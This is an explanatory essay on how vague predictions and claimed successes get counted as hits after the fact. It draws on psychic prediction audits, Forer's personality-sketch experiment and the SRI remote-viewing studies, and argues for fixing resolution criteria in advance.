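# Lenient grading after the fact: how vague predictions and claimed AI successes get counted as hits, and how to fix the criteria in advance

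## How a vague claim comes to be counted as correct

Lenient grading after the fact means judging a prediction or a claim of success once the outcome is known, and accepting a loose resemblance as proof that the claim was right. Fortune-tellers have long profited from it, and it also affects how people score political experts, technology forecasts and, more recently, the achievements of AI systems. The usual remedy is to write down what would count as correct before anyone knows the outcome.

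In an invented example, a commentator writes in January that "a major technology company will soon face a serious crisis". In March a phone maker recalls a model whose batteries overheat. In October the head of a social network resigns after an employee leaks documents. Two years later a chip maker loses a third of its market value in a week. A sympathetic reader could say that the commentator predicted any of these. The commentator never had to say which company, what kind of crisis or by when, so a quite different misfortune would have counted too.

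Here, a prediction is a statement about an outcome that the speaker does not yet know. A claimed success is a later statement that the outcome matches the prediction, or that a person or system did what it set out to do. The grader is the person or model that decides whether the prediction or claim matches the outcome. Language models now often do this job, and they make errors too. Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether a prediction or claim counts as correct. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) calls them the "question specification". A hit is a claim that the grader counted as correct. The denominator is the total number of claims or attempts, including those nobody mentions afterwards. A decoy is a wrong outcome that an experimenter shows the grader alongside the true one. Decoys measure the chance match rate, which is how often a grader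 would accept claims from someone who knew nothing about the outcome.

The commentator wrote no resolution criteria, so the grader has to supply them after the outcome is known. Retrospective matching is deciding what a claim meant, or which outcome it referred to, after learning the outcome. Lenient matching is accepting a loose resemblance as a hit. The two usually occur together, but a grader could still choose a strict meaning after learning the outcome.

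### Five freedoms of a late grader

Someone who grades claims after the fact can decide what the words meant, which event they referred to, how long to wait, which claims to count, and how much partial credit to give those that were only partly right.

Anyone with the measurements can check a 1972 forecast that put the concentration of carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by the year 2000. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* contrasts forecasts of that sort with one from 1964, which said that a "central data storage facility" with wide access would be in operation between 1971 and 1991. A grader who wants to count this as a hit can point to a library database or the early internet, though another could object that neither was central. People also interpret words for likelihood differently. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of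 imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier research in which people's readings of "likely" ranged from 0.3 to 0.8.

A prophetic verse seems to come true because readers can choose which event it describes. In 1997 Neil Marshall, a student at Brock University, made up a quatrain in the style of the sixteenth-century astrologer Nostradamus to show how easy such verses are to write; the fact-checking site Snopes traces its history. It begins "In the City of God there will be a great thunder" and goes on to mention two brothers, a fortress and a great leader. Marshall pointed out that the City of God could be Mecca, Medina or Rome, among other places. People took the verse for a genuine prophecy of the attacks on New York on 11 September 2001, so the next day Finney (2001) quoted Marshall's explanation in a mailing-list post, *Re: hmmm... Nostradamus*.

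A prediction that something will happen "soon" has no date by which it can be marked wrong. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, said in a master class published by Edge (2015) that high-status pundits say dramatic things without giving conditions, a time frame or a likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. A deadline alone does not fix this. The US Geological Survey (USGS) page *Can you predict earthquakes* gives, as an example of a worthless prediction, a magnitude 4 earthquake somewhere in the United States within 30 days. That prediction has a date range and a magnitude, but some earthquake will always fit it. The USGS also objects to predictors who claim success when an earthquake "remotely fits" their prediction, even though the place, date or size was wildly different.

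A performer known as B.D. used nearly all of this latitude in a single card effect at Harvard in May 1972. Diaconis, a statistician who attended as a magician, describes it in *Statistical Problems in ESP Research* (1978). Onlookers shuffled a red deck and a blue deck, then one named the ace of spades and another the three of hearts. They turned up cards from both decks in pairs until one of the named cards appeared, the three of hearts from the red deck. B.D. shouted "Fourteen". The onlookers counted 14 more cards into the blue deck and found its three of hearts.

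B.D. had not said beforehand what would count as a success. Two threes of hearts turning up together would have amazed the room, as would two aces of spades, an ace against a three, the right card in fifteenth place, or the ace of spades in the fourteenth or fifteenth. Diaconis put the chance of some such success at more than one in eight, compared with one in 52 for naming one card at one position in a full shuffled deck. He calls the technique exploiting "multiple end points". A three of diamonds would have passed as "close", and after one near miss B.D. rubbed his eyes and complained of trouble seeing the suits. Most of the audience met complete misses with sympathy and did not hold them against him, so in practice those misses were not counted as attempts.

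### The chance of a match without foresight

A short formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose that a claim fits any one candidate event with probability p, and that there are m candidate events, independent of one another. The claim misses one event with probability 1 − p and misses all of them with probability (1 − p)^m. The chance of at least one fit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^m

Suppose 40 companies count as "major", and each has a 5% chance in a given year of some trouble that a grader would accept as a "serious crisis". Then p = 0.05, m = 40, and the chance of at least one such crisis is about 0.87. A commentator who knows nothing about the companies but predicts a crisis every year will be "right" in roughly seven years out of eight. The average number of events that fit the prediction is m times p, or two a year. Plus Magazine's *What coincidence* makes the same point about coincidences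 in general, that when there are many possible events, at least one is likely to happen even if each is improbable.

*Lecture 5*, a set of course notes on coincidences, applies the same formula to birthdays. The chance that at least one of the other 84 people in a lecture hall shares your birthday is about 0.21, but the chance that at least two people in the hall share a birthday is very nearly 1. A grader who chooses the criteria after seeing the outcome can in effect count any match as a hit, rather than only the match that was predicted.

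Loose words and generous partial credit raise p. Leaving the event and the waiting time open raises m. If "soon" may mean three years, the 40 company-years become 120 and the chance of a fit rises to about 0.998. Selective counting works differently and can mislead even when the claims are precise. Someone who makes 50 exact predictions, each with a 2% chance of coming true by luck, has a 64% chance of at least one hit, which will look impressive if the misses are forgotten.

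This result depends on the assumption of independence. A market crash hits many technology companies together, and if all 40 always had the same outcome, the chance of a fit would drop back to 5%. Dependence can also favour the predictor. Earthquakes cluster, so a scheme that announces another earthquake after each one will beat a "chance" level calculated for independent events. *Testing earthquake predictions* (2008) attributes such successes to bad tests, not good predictions. It is therefore safer to measure the chance match rate than to derive it. If a grader who does not know which outcome is real accepts 17 decoys out of 20, the rate is about 0.85.

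### What a hit is worth as evidence

A hit is evidence that the predictor had foresight only to the extent that foresight made the match more likely. The strength of this evidence is the chance of a match with foresight divided by the chance of a match without it. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor, and Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence* defines it this way for a single hypothesis. Multiplying the prior odds of foresight by the Bayes factor gives the new odds.

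A person with real insight into the industry might score a match with the commentator's sentence 95% of the time. Insight helps a great deal with a strict claim, such as that one named company will replace its chief executive before 31 December. But even a well-informed person gets details wrong, so the chance of a match might be 40% with insight and 2% without it. These figures are illustrative.

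| | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a match with foresight | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Chance of a match without foresight | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Evidence ratio | about 1.1 | 20 |
| Average hits in ten claims, with foresight | 9.5 | 4 |
| Average hits in ten claims, without foresight | 8.7 | 0.2 |

A reader who initially gives the commentator a 1% chance of having foresight should raise that to about 1.1% after a lenient hit and to about 17% after a strict one. The strict rule yields fewer hits, but each is much stronger evidence. People usually miss this because nine hits out of ten sounds far better than four out of ten. Neither figure means much without the rate of matches expected by chance.

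In *Science*, a lecture on how to tell science from pseudo-science, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) reached a similar rule without the arithmetic. He argued that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, meaning that without the theory we would have expected a result incompatible with it. His example was Einstein's claim that the sun's gravity shifts the apparent position of stars seen near it, which photographs taken during an eclipse could have refuted. He contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology, which attributes feelings of inferiority both to a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and to a man who gives his life trying to save the child. If a theory fits both cases equally well, the ratio is 1 and neither case supports it. Popper called it "a typical soothsayer's trick" to make predictions of this kind, which are too vague to fail.

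### Hindsight bias, lying and fair reading

Hindsight bias is a related problem, and people often confuse the two. *Hindsight bias* (2012), a review of a literature of more than 800 papers, describes it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that came before an event. Fischhoff reported the classic experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). In one design, which LessWrong's *Hindsight bias* recounts, students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and estimated how probable each of four outcomes had been. Four groups were each told that a different outcome was the real one, and a fifth group was told nothing. Fischhoff found that people judged an outcome more likely after being told it had happened, whether or not it had, and were largely unaware of the effect.

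Attempts to replicate that study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, from 2021, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect (d = 0.60), and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The evidence for hindsight bias goes well beyond that study, however. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that the bias has appeared in a wide variety of laboratory and real settings, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect. A grader's promise to be careful is therefore a weak safeguard.

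Hindsight bias distorts a person's judgement of how likely something was, while lenient matching is a fault in the rule for what counts as a hit. Someone can have the bias about a precise claim ("everybody knew she would win"), and a crude keyword search can match leniently without any hindsight bias. In a human grader, the bias contributes to lenient matching. Lehner and colleagues, for example, expected forecasters to remember a phrase like "fair chance" as having meant a high probability if the event occurred and a low one if it did not.

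Lying is different again, because the liar changes the record. The version of Marshall's verse that spread after the attacks had extra lines about "two metal birds" and the eleventh day of the ninth month. According to the Museum of Hoaxes' *Nostradamus Predicted 9/11*, an anonymous prankster apparently wrote those lines afterwards. They were specific enough that nobody needed leniency to match them to the attacks. B.D. cheated as well. Diaconis saw him glance at the bottom card of a deck and keep track of where it went. Stricter criteria would not have stopped him from cheating, though they would have left him fewer ways to succeed honestly. Leakage also needs separate treatment. It happens when information about the outcome reaches the predictor before it answers. In language models, it often takes the form of contamination, where the training data already contained the answer.

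Vague wording does not have to lead to lenient grading, however. Lehner and colleagues took 237 forecast events from 14 published documents on political affairs, keeping the original wording even where it was egregiously vague. The documents came from the US intelligence community and from Stratfor and Jane's, two private publishers of intelligence analysis. One group of readers estimated the probabilities the documents conveyed. Separate raters judged whether each event had happened, without seeing the documents or knowing whether the author had expected it, and they could answer that they did not know. When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. They disagreed on whether Turkey had eliminated a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, so that event went unscored. Of the 237 events, 187 received a verdict.

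The study also checked whether hindsight had biased the readers. They had estimated the probabilities for 11 documents years after the events, and for three documents beforehand. If knowing the outcome had influenced them, the later estimates should have looked more accurate. They looked slightly less accurate, with a mean error of 0.37 against 0.31. The comparison is small, the documents differ, and the researchers do not claim that the result holds generally. It is still decent evidence that vague forecasts can get a fair reading when the person judging the event does not know what the forecaster said about it.

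### When grading is too strict

Forecasters have a case for loose wording. Some told Lehner and colleagues that numerical probabilities suggest false precision. They also said that a phrase such as "backing down" describes a real event, in which a government accepts an option it likes less than the one it had asked for. A grader who counts only a formal surrender as backing down would mark such a forecast wrong even when the forecaster had understood the situation well.

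Numerical forecasts can have the same problem. The 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in 2000, and the measured level was about 370. The forecast missed the exact figure, but it was fairly good for a large rise over 28 years. It would have counted as a hit under a 3% tolerance set in 1972, but choosing that tolerance now, with the answer known, would be retrospective matching.

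Hostile graders have the same five freedoms as friendly ones. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then chief executive of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would get "any significant market share". Shortform's *Superforecasting Summary*, a digest of a book by Tetlock, cites this as a forecast that looks spectacularly wrong but is too vague to judge. "Significant" has no threshold, and the market could be smartphones in America or all mobile phones worldwide. A critic who picks American smartphones can easily show that Ballmer was wrong. His forecast looks much better when measured against all phones sold worldwide over the iPhone's first few years.

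Making a rule stricter does not always add evidence. Suppose a rule requires the exact day and wording of an announcement, so that a person with foresight succeeds one time in a hundred and a guesser one time in a thousand. The ratio of their success rates is 10, but the person with foresight would need about a hundred claims, on average, to get one hit. If the rule depends on details that foresight does not help predict, the ratio is 1, as it is when the rule is so loose that any outcome counts as a hit.

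Even careful criteria can fail to capture what their author meant to ask. In a discussion of *Systematizing epistemics*, an essay on how to resolve forecasts, one participant agreed that a question's wording often differs from its intent but still doubted that graders should rely more on principles. The participant thought uncertainty about how a question would resolve does more harm than the occasional wrong answer.

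## Twenty-one years of Australian psychic predictions

Psychics rarely publish a full list of their misses, so Australian Skeptics, a group that investigates paranormal claims, spent 12 years compiling one. Its chief investigator, Richard Saunders, and a changing team of volunteers collected more than 3,800 predictions that 207 people had published in Australia between 2000 and 2020, and judged 11% of them correct. In *The Great Australian Psychic Prediction Project*, Saunders (2021) uses "psychic" for anyone who claimed paranormal knowledge of the future, including astrologers.

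### How the volunteers collected and graded the predictions

Saunders went through back issues of magazines such as *New Idea* and *Woman's Day* page by page in state libraries. The team also searched newspaper archives, broadcasts, websites and YouTube. They kept a copy of each source, with timestamps for web pages, to show that the prediction came before the event. They included successes that psychics claimed afterwards only if they could find the original prediction. Some predictions no longer survive in any archive, so the database is a large but incomplete sample. The team also split long predictions into parts so that graders didn't have to give partial credit to the whole. A 2001 paragraph about the actress Cate Blanchett, for example, became four entries, with verdicts that included correct, wrong and unknown.

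They sorted the predictions into five categories. They marked 53% as wrong and 11% as correct, using those labels where they thought any reasonable person would agree. They marked 19% as too vague, such as "A major Hollywood couple, with connections to Europe, will go their separate ways". They marked another 15% as expected, meaning that the prediction came true but was too obvious to suggest any special ability, such as one psychic's prediction that a well-known American comedian would die. The last 2% were unknown, often because the predictions concerned private matters, such as whether Nicole Kidman would have minor surgery.

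Saunders did much of the early grading himself, and a small team joined him for several weekends in 2016. From June 2020, a group of five to ten people met on Zoom every week for more than a year. At each two-hour session, Saunders supplied a prediction, and the others searched online for what had happened and discussed it. He made the final decision when they disagreed, and many of the doubtful cases were graded as too vague. Skeptical Inquirer's *Pondering the Published Predictions of Prominent Psychics*, by the grader Rob Palmer, describes one search, for a psychic's prediction that a global charity "could appeal" to Kidman in 2016. The group found no news of it but did not mark the prediction wrong, because they might have missed something.

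### One set of verdicts, five success rates

The 11% figure is the share of all predictions judged correct. The table shows how it changes when a different rule is applied to the same verdicts. It also includes a control group. In late 2016, Saunders and seven volunteers, none of whom claimed psychic powers, published 162 predictions for 2017. Of these, 27.2% were judged correct, 61.1% wrong, 10.5% expected and 1.2% vague.

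| What counts as a hit | Out of which predictions | Psychics | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | All | 11% | 27% |
| Correct | Only those marked correct or wrong | 17% | 31% |
| Correct or expected | All | 26% | 38% |
| Correct or expected | All except vague and unknown | 33% | 38% |
| Correct, expected or vague | All | 45% | 39% |

The psychics' success rate quadruples from the top row to the bottom, although the verdicts on the predictions are the same throughout. Under the strictest rule, the control group did about two and a half times as well as the psychics, but under the loosest, the psychics did better. Nearly a fifth of the psychics' predictions were vague, compared with two of the control group's 162.

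Psychics can score even higher when they grade themselves. Sarah Kulkens and her mother Kerry listed 176 of their predictions on a web page in 2006 and ticked about 75% as having come true. They ticked a prediction that anti-gravity would be used to lift heavy objects, which Saunders's team marked wrong, and another of "The start of major Earth changes", which the team marked too vague. The database holds 213 predictions by Kerry Kulkens, of which the team marked ten (4.69%) correct.

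Australian media were just as generous to a psychic known as Harry T, reporting in April 2020 that he had predicted COVID-19 in an email to a breakfast show four years earlier. Viewers saw four points from the email but not the email itself. One was that more people would get sick, "almost like the flu", and another was that Australia was the safest place to be. Saunders left the email out of the database because it had never been published, but he still graded the four points, marking one as wrong, one as too vague and two as expected.

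### Did ordinary guessers beat the psychics?

Members of the control group chose their own subjects and used what they knew about the world, and Saunders suggests that "more educated guess work" may explain their score. Media coverage soon overstated the result by treating their predictions as random guesses. LADbible (2022) reported that the psychics had done worse than non-psychics "who just made random guesses", and the British magazine *The Skeptic* reprinted Saunders's report under a headline saying that psychics "perform worse than random chance".

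If the control group's 162 predictions were independent, the margin of error on its 27% is about seven percentage points either way, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The choice of subjects could explain it, because the two groups weren't given the same questions. Georgina Walker, who has the most entries in the database, made 277 predictions, about 88% of them on celebrities. Someone who predicts that a popular government will survive the year should be right more often than someone who predicts an actress's divorce, whether or not either is psychic.

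Saunders also had the final say on how the psychics' predictions were graded, although he was one of the eight people they were compared with. Sceptics can be lenient with their own guesses. The investigator Benjamin Radford, who claimed no powers, made predictions for 2010 to show that ordinary guesses could outdo psychics. In *Skeptics Psychic Predictions Repeat Common Mistake*, Colavito (2011) accused him of twisting some of them into hits afterwards. Saunders later thanked Radford in his report as one of the project's many helpers. Saunders calls the control group "more of a talking point", and the comparison is too weak to be much more than that.

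### What sceptical graders could have changed

All the graders came from the sceptics' side, and they knew how events had turned out. Saunders told Eggo in the interview *Richard Saunders, on testing nearly 4,000 psychic predictions* that they had never thought to invite people from the paranormal community. He argued that a great many cases needed no judgement because, for example, a candidate either won an election or did not. He also suspected that a team of psychics would have reported much better results.

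His argument works well for most of the predictions marked wrong. Even a lenient grader would have to mark wrong a prediction that Hillary Clinton would become president in 2017. If all the predictions marked wrong were graded correctly, regrading the rest could not raise the success rate above 47%.

It works less well for the predictions marked expected. The graders looked at past trends in weather, earthquakes and the economy, but they judged whether an event had been obvious beforehand after learning that it had happened, which left room for hindsight bias. They also left safe predictions out of the hits when they came true, but would have counted them as wrong if they had failed. Both faults lower the psychics' score. At most, correcting them would mean marking every expected prediction correct, which would raise the rate to 26%.

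Other errors favoured the psychics, and Palmer (2022) admits that the group was often too generous. The group marked as "correct" the predictions that the Australian cricket team would do very well on tour and that the singer Kylie Minogue would have no pregnancy or children in 2006. The Minogue prediction was about as safe as another psychic's doubt that the Western Bulldogs, one of 17 teams in a football league, would win the premiership, yet the group marked that one "expected".

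The graders were also inconsistent about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Kerry Kulkens had predicted that year that terrorists would target major American cities, with "a lot of carnage", and Saunders marked this correct. The team also listed 210 major events, ten for each year, to show what psychics had missed, and Palmer includes the attacks among those that nobody predicted. Kulkens's prediction would fail a strict rule requiring a date, a method or a named city. But it was a hit under the rule the team used for everyone else, so the attacks do not belong on the list of missed events.

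The sceptics' leanings could therefore have moved many predictions between correct, expected and too vague, but they are unlikely to have hidden a psychic who kept naming events in detail before they happened. We can't tell from the 11% whether the psychics beat chance, because the project never measured how often predictions would match events by chance. Saunders notes that a correct call on a cricket series between two teams counts as much in the database as a long shot. Of 57 predictions about the Melbourne Cup horse race, he marked about 20% correct, but only five named the winner. The overall rate stayed between 6% and 14% every year, and the team called 11% "The Saunders Number". The steady rate suggests that the psychics made similar kinds of predictions each year and that the graders treated them alike. To find out how many hits were luck, the project would need to grade the predictions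 against decoys, such as the events of a different year.

### Forer's personality sketch

Decades earlier, Bertram Forer, a clinical psychologist in Los Angeles, had measured something close to a chance match rate for descriptions of people. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about topics such as their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, taken largely from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself".

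The students rated the sketch from zero to five for how well it revealed their basic characteristics, then marked each statement true, false or uncertain. They gave it an average rating of 4.3 and accepted an average of 10.2 of the 13 statements, or 79%, even though Forer had not used their answers to write the sketch. A client's agreement with 79% of an astrologer's reading is therefore no sign of insight. Even a reading accepted in full would score only about 1.3 times as high as Forer's.

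Many of the students' answers were probably accurate. Thirty-eight of the 39 agreed that they tended to be self-critical, as most people are at times, though only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were "pretty unrealistic". But the students mistakenly treated a description that fitted almost anyone as evidence that the questionnaire worked. Forer called checking a description by asking its subject "personal validation". DW's *The psychology behind why we believe in horoscopes* calls it subjective validation and describes it as part of a wider tendency to prefer positive and personal statements and reject negative or less personal ones.

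The students erred more when rating the sketch as a whole than when judging single statements. Sixteen gave the sketch a perfect five, although only two had accepted every statement. The harshest critic accepted just five statements and gave the sketch a two, but still gave the questionnaire four out of five. Students' ratings of the questionnaire were not significantly related to the number of statements they accepted. These results are a good reason to grade a long prediction piece by piece, as the Australian team did.

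Forer then told the class about the trick. Three weeks later, he asked the 32 students present to write down the ratings they remembered giving. Half of the 16 who had given the sketch a five now remembered a lower rating, and nobody remembered a higher one. Forer thought they were protecting their self-esteem. The experiment used a single class, and the students may have been more trusting because their own lecturer had devised the questionnaire. Forer also gave nobody a sketch based on their real answers, so the experiment could not test whether the questionnaire had any value.

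### Three psychics and three students

The Australian control group would have been more informative if it had answered the same questions as the psychics. *An Experimental Test of Psychic Detection* (Wiseman, West and Stemman, 1996) describes a test that met this condition, arranged for a television documentary. The researchers recruited three British psychics and, on the day of filming, three psychology students who claimed no psychic powers. Everyone handled three objects from solved crimes, including a scarf and a shoe, and said whatever came to mind.

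Each person then received a shuffled list of 18 statements, six true of each crime, and had to pick the six that belonged to each. Random guessing would get two out of six right on average. The psychics averaged 2.1 and the students 2.3, and nobody's score differed significantly from chance. The researchers had fixed the right answers before anyone chose, so this part of the test left no room for lenient matching.

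A fixed list could miss something accurate that a psychic had said aloud, so the researchers scored the spoken comments too. A helper split the comments into single statements and shuffled the statements about each crime. Two judges who had read about the crimes then rated every statement from one (very inaccurate) to seven (very accurate). The psychics made 39 statements and averaged 3.8. The students made 20, and the paper gives their average as 5.63, though the three individual scores it lists average 5.2. Wiseman (1998) rounded the results to four and five in a later newspaper article, *Money for old rope?*, and concluded that "Intelligent guessing outperformed psychic hunches".

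That goes further than the data allow. With three people in each group, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Averaging also favors people who make only a few safe remarks, and most participants correctly guessed that the scarf had been used in a strangling. The experiment does support the narrower finding that the psychics were no more accurate than the students. The judges knew the answers, as the Australian graders did, but they rated both groups' statements about the same crimes in shuffled order, so any leniency should have helped both groups about equally.

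When the researchers revealed the crimes on camera, the three students thought they had done badly, while the three psychics thought they had done very well. One psychic had said that a woman was raped and murdered, which he now called "the fundamental theme of the crime". He did not recall that he had also wrongly placed the murder in Tottenham Court Road. When he learned that another object came from the killing of a policeman, he recalled a dream he had taken to be about a different officer's murder and decided it had been about this one. Soon afterwards he said on a BBC chat show that he had proved his abilities in laboratories.

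## Remote viewing and the blind matching of descriptions to places

In the early 1970s Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff, physicists at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, began testing whether people could describe distant places without using their senses. They called this "remote viewing". Their subjects could say whatever came to mind, as psychics do, but the judge did not know which place each description was meant to fit. The judge compared every description with every place in the series, so the wrong places served as decoys.

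The first results appeared in *Nature* as *Information transmission under conditions of sensory shielding* (1974). *A Perceptual Channel for Information Transfer over Kilometer Distances* (Puthoff and Targ, 1976) describes the full procedure. For each session, an SRI manager drew a card at random from a set kept in a safe. The cards named more than 100 places near the institute. A small team drove to the chosen place while the subject waited with an experimenter who did not know the destination. For the next 15 minutes (30 for the first subject), the subject talked into a tape recorder and made drawings. Afterwards the team took the subject to see the place.

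People found these visits very persuasive. The psychologist David Marks, who became the main critic of the experiments, tried the procedure himself and called the experience "compelling and direct and, on occasion, eerie" (*Remote Viewing Revisited*, 1982). But an informal comparison on the spot leaves a lot of room for lenient matching. For a swimming pool complex, Pat Price, a former police commissioner, drew a rectangular pool of 60 by 89 feet and a round one 120 feet across. The real pools measured 75 by 100 feet and 110 feet across. Price also mistook the site for a water filtration plant and drew tanks that were not there. Someone who sees only this drawing and these pools can count the similar shapes as a hit and overlook the errors. Puthoff and Targ had a general reason to do this, because they thought subjects often got shapes right and functions wrong.

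The formal judging took away this freedom. After nine sessions with Price, a judge took the nine transcripts, unlabelled and in random order, to each of the nine places and ranked them there from best match to worst. Such a judge can still be lenient, but doesn't know which transcript is the right one and so can't favour it. A vague description that suits all nine places has no advantage at the place it was meant to describe.

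### What a guesser would score

If a judge guesses which of nine transcripts goes with which of nine places, using each once, each transcript has a one in nine chance of being paired with the right place, so the average number of correct pairings is 9 × 1/9 = 1. There are 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 possible arrangements. About 37% of them have no correct pairings and another 37% have exactly one. Only 37 arrangements have seven or more, so the chance of guessing that well is about 1 in 10,000.

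A count of correct pairings leaves out near misses, so the SRI researchers used the ranks. An invented series with three places shows how to turn ranks into a probability. Transcript 1 belongs to the harbour, transcript 2 to the church and transcript 3 to the tower.

| Rank given at | Transcript 1 | Transcript 2 | Transcript 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Church | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Tower | 1 | 3 | 2 |

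The ranks of the correct transcripts add up to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If the subject knew nothing, the judge's ranks would be unrelated to the true pairing, and each of the six ways of assigning transcripts to places would be equally likely to be the true one. The six totals are 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 9. Only one is as low as 4, so the probability of doing this well by luck is one in six.

With nine places, guessing gives an average rank total of 45, and a perfect score is 9. Price's total was 16, because the judge ranked the correct transcript first at seven places, third at a church and sixth at a toll plaza. Puthoff, Targ and May (1979), in *Experimental Psi Research*, counted 32 arrangements that would have given a total of 16 or less, about 1 in 11,000 of all possible arrangements. Five more SRI scientists matched the Price transcripts to the places and got 7, 6, 5, 3 and 3 right.

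The 1976 paper used a different formula, which treated the rankings at the nine places as independent. They probably weren't, because a judge who has ranked a transcript first at one place will hesitate to rank it first at another. The National Academies' *Paranormal Phenomena* (1988), a chapter in a review of ways to enhance human performance, explains the error with an example of two places. Two independent guesses would both be right one time in four. But a judge who uses each transcript only once gets either both right or both wrong, so guessing gives a perfect score half the time.

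The error visibly affected the result for the second subject, Hella Hammid, a photographer. Her correct transcripts ranked first at five places and second at four, and the 1976 paper put the chance of this at 1.8 in a million. But someone guessing at random, using each transcript once, would get all nine pairings right 2.8 times in a million, so the paper's figure made her imperfect score rarer than a perfect one. Puthoff and colleagues found that five of their six series remained statistically significant after they corrected the method. The National Academies cite a recalculation by the researcher J. E. Kennedy in which only two did. By either calculation, luck is a poor explanation for Price's score.

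### Cues to the order of the sessions

Marks, of the University of Otago in New Zealand, ran similar experiments with his colleague Richard Kammann. *Information transmission in remote viewing experiments* (Marks and Kammann, 1978) reported that none of their judges could match the transcripts accurately. A failed replication does not show what went wrong in the original, so they also examined the material that the SRI judge had used. Targ and Puthoff would not supply the full set of transcripts, but their main judge, Arthur Hastings, lent Marks all nine from the Price series and showed him six of Hammid's nine.

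Besides descriptions, the transcripts contained dates, times and remarks about earlier sessions. In one, Targ encouraged Price by saying "Nothing like having 3 successes behind you", which identified it as the fourth session. Four of the six Hammid transcripts included dates.

Knowing the order of the transcripts helps only a judge who also knows the order of the places. Marks found that SRI had given Hastings the list of Price's places in the order of the visits. Puthoff denied this in a 1978 letter, then conceded in 1980 that it had happened "inadvertently (through an error)". For the Hammid series, Hastings received one shuffled list, a map, and a set of pages whose order closely followed the order of the visits (a correlation of 0.83).

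Marks then tested how accurately judges could match transcripts to places from the cues alone. He gave people in New Zealand, about 12,000 kilometres from the places, the list of Price's places and only the extraneous remarks from each transcript. These judges matched the series as accurately as Hastings had. Three people did the same for the six Hammid transcripts, using 24 cues, the lists and the map. Their rank totals were 10, 8 and 8, compared with 9 for the SRI judge and an average of 21 expected from guessing.

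One of the three judges explained his or her reasoning. The judge used the cues to sort the six transcripts into pairs from the same day. In one pair Targ was the traveller, and Hammid complained that his parting words, "I'll see you in church", had clouded her mind. The judge assigned this pair to the church and the merry-go-round. A later transcript mentioned a pumpkin field that Hammid had already seen, so the pumpkin patch had to belong to an earlier pair. The map showed a railway bridge near the patch, so the judge paired the two, which left a footbridge and a parking garage for the last pair. Four of the six matches were right. The judge swapped the church and the merry-go-round, because Targ had made his joke about church before the trip to the merry-go-round.

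Marks puts the chance of that result at 1 in 1,000, which is too small. His figure agrees with the 1976 table, which assumed independent ranks. A guesser gets at least four of six pairings right in 16 of 720 arrangements, or about 1 in 45. The judge also benefited because the team had visited neighbouring places one after the other. Random draws from a list of 100 places should seldom produce that order, so either the judge was lucky or the draw was not fully random.

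Neither point makes the original result good evidence for remote viewing. The matching from cues does not prove that Hastings relied on them, and Marks goes too far in concluding from it alone that the experiments provide "no evidence whatsoever". But a judge with these materials could score about as well whether or not the subject had seen anything, so the Bayes factor for a high score was close to 1.

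### Judging the transcripts again

If the cues explained the result, removing them should have made the matches disappear. Marks and Kammann removed the cues from the five Price transcripts that nobody had yet discussed in print and gave them to two research psychologists, who matched them to the places no better than chance. This was a weak test, because even a perfect set of five pairings would happen by luck 1 time in 120, and the two judges may have been bad at the task.

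Charles Tart, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, tried again with all nine. He published the results in *Nature* in 1980, in a reply with Puthoff and Targ. An earlier manuscript by Puthoff and Targ (1979), *Information Transmission in Remote Viewing Experiments*, includes Tart's account. He argued that a judge needs skill and motivation to pick out accurate details among "guesses and generalities", so he first tested two candidates on five transcripts from another successful SRI series. He chose the candidate who matched all five correctly over the one who matched only one.

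He then deleted every phrase in the Price transcripts that could hint at the order of the sessions and shuffled both the transcripts and the list of places. The new judge visited each place and rated each transcript from 0 to 100 for resemblance. The correct transcript received the highest rating at seven of the nine places, including a rating of 100 at four of them. At the church, the judge gave the correct transcript 0 and the toll plaza transcript 80. By counting the possible ways to match transcripts to places, Puthoff and colleagues put the chance of a result this good at 8 in 362,880. The result was slightly stronger than in the original judging.

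This was a serious reply, and some of the descriptions do match their places in content. Price named Hoover Tower, a landmark at Stanford, when the team was there, and he described "a little boat jetty or boat dock" when they were at a marina. A judge could match those transcripts to their places without knowing the dates. But the researchers chose these examples to quote, and we don't know how likely a local man would be to guess a famous local tower.

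Marks answered in *Nature* in 1981 that Tart had edited the transcripts while knowing the correct pairings. An editor who knows the pairings may unintentionally delete unhelpful remarks more readily than helpful ones. Marks also doubted that the new judge could have avoided everything already published about the series. Tart's method of choosing her is another problem, because he had removed the cues from the test set himself. If he had missed any, the test would have favoured a candidate who was good at using them.

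Other researchers could not check the editing until July 1985, when the transcripts became available. In 1986 Marks and Christopher Scott reported in *Nature* that Tart's edited versions still contained cues. Two years later, the National Academies considered the argument over the obvious cues unsettled, but thought it had drawn attention away from a worse problem.

### Why editing could not repair the test

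The subject saw each place before the next session began. In 1979, Kennedy and Ray Hyman, a psychologist and critic of parapsychology, independently pointed out that this would influence the later descriptions. A subject who visited Hoover Tower yesterday is unlikely to describe it today, so today's transcript will fit the tower badly and a judge will tend to correctly rule it out. Editing the transcript can't remove this clue, because the subject need not mention the tower at all.

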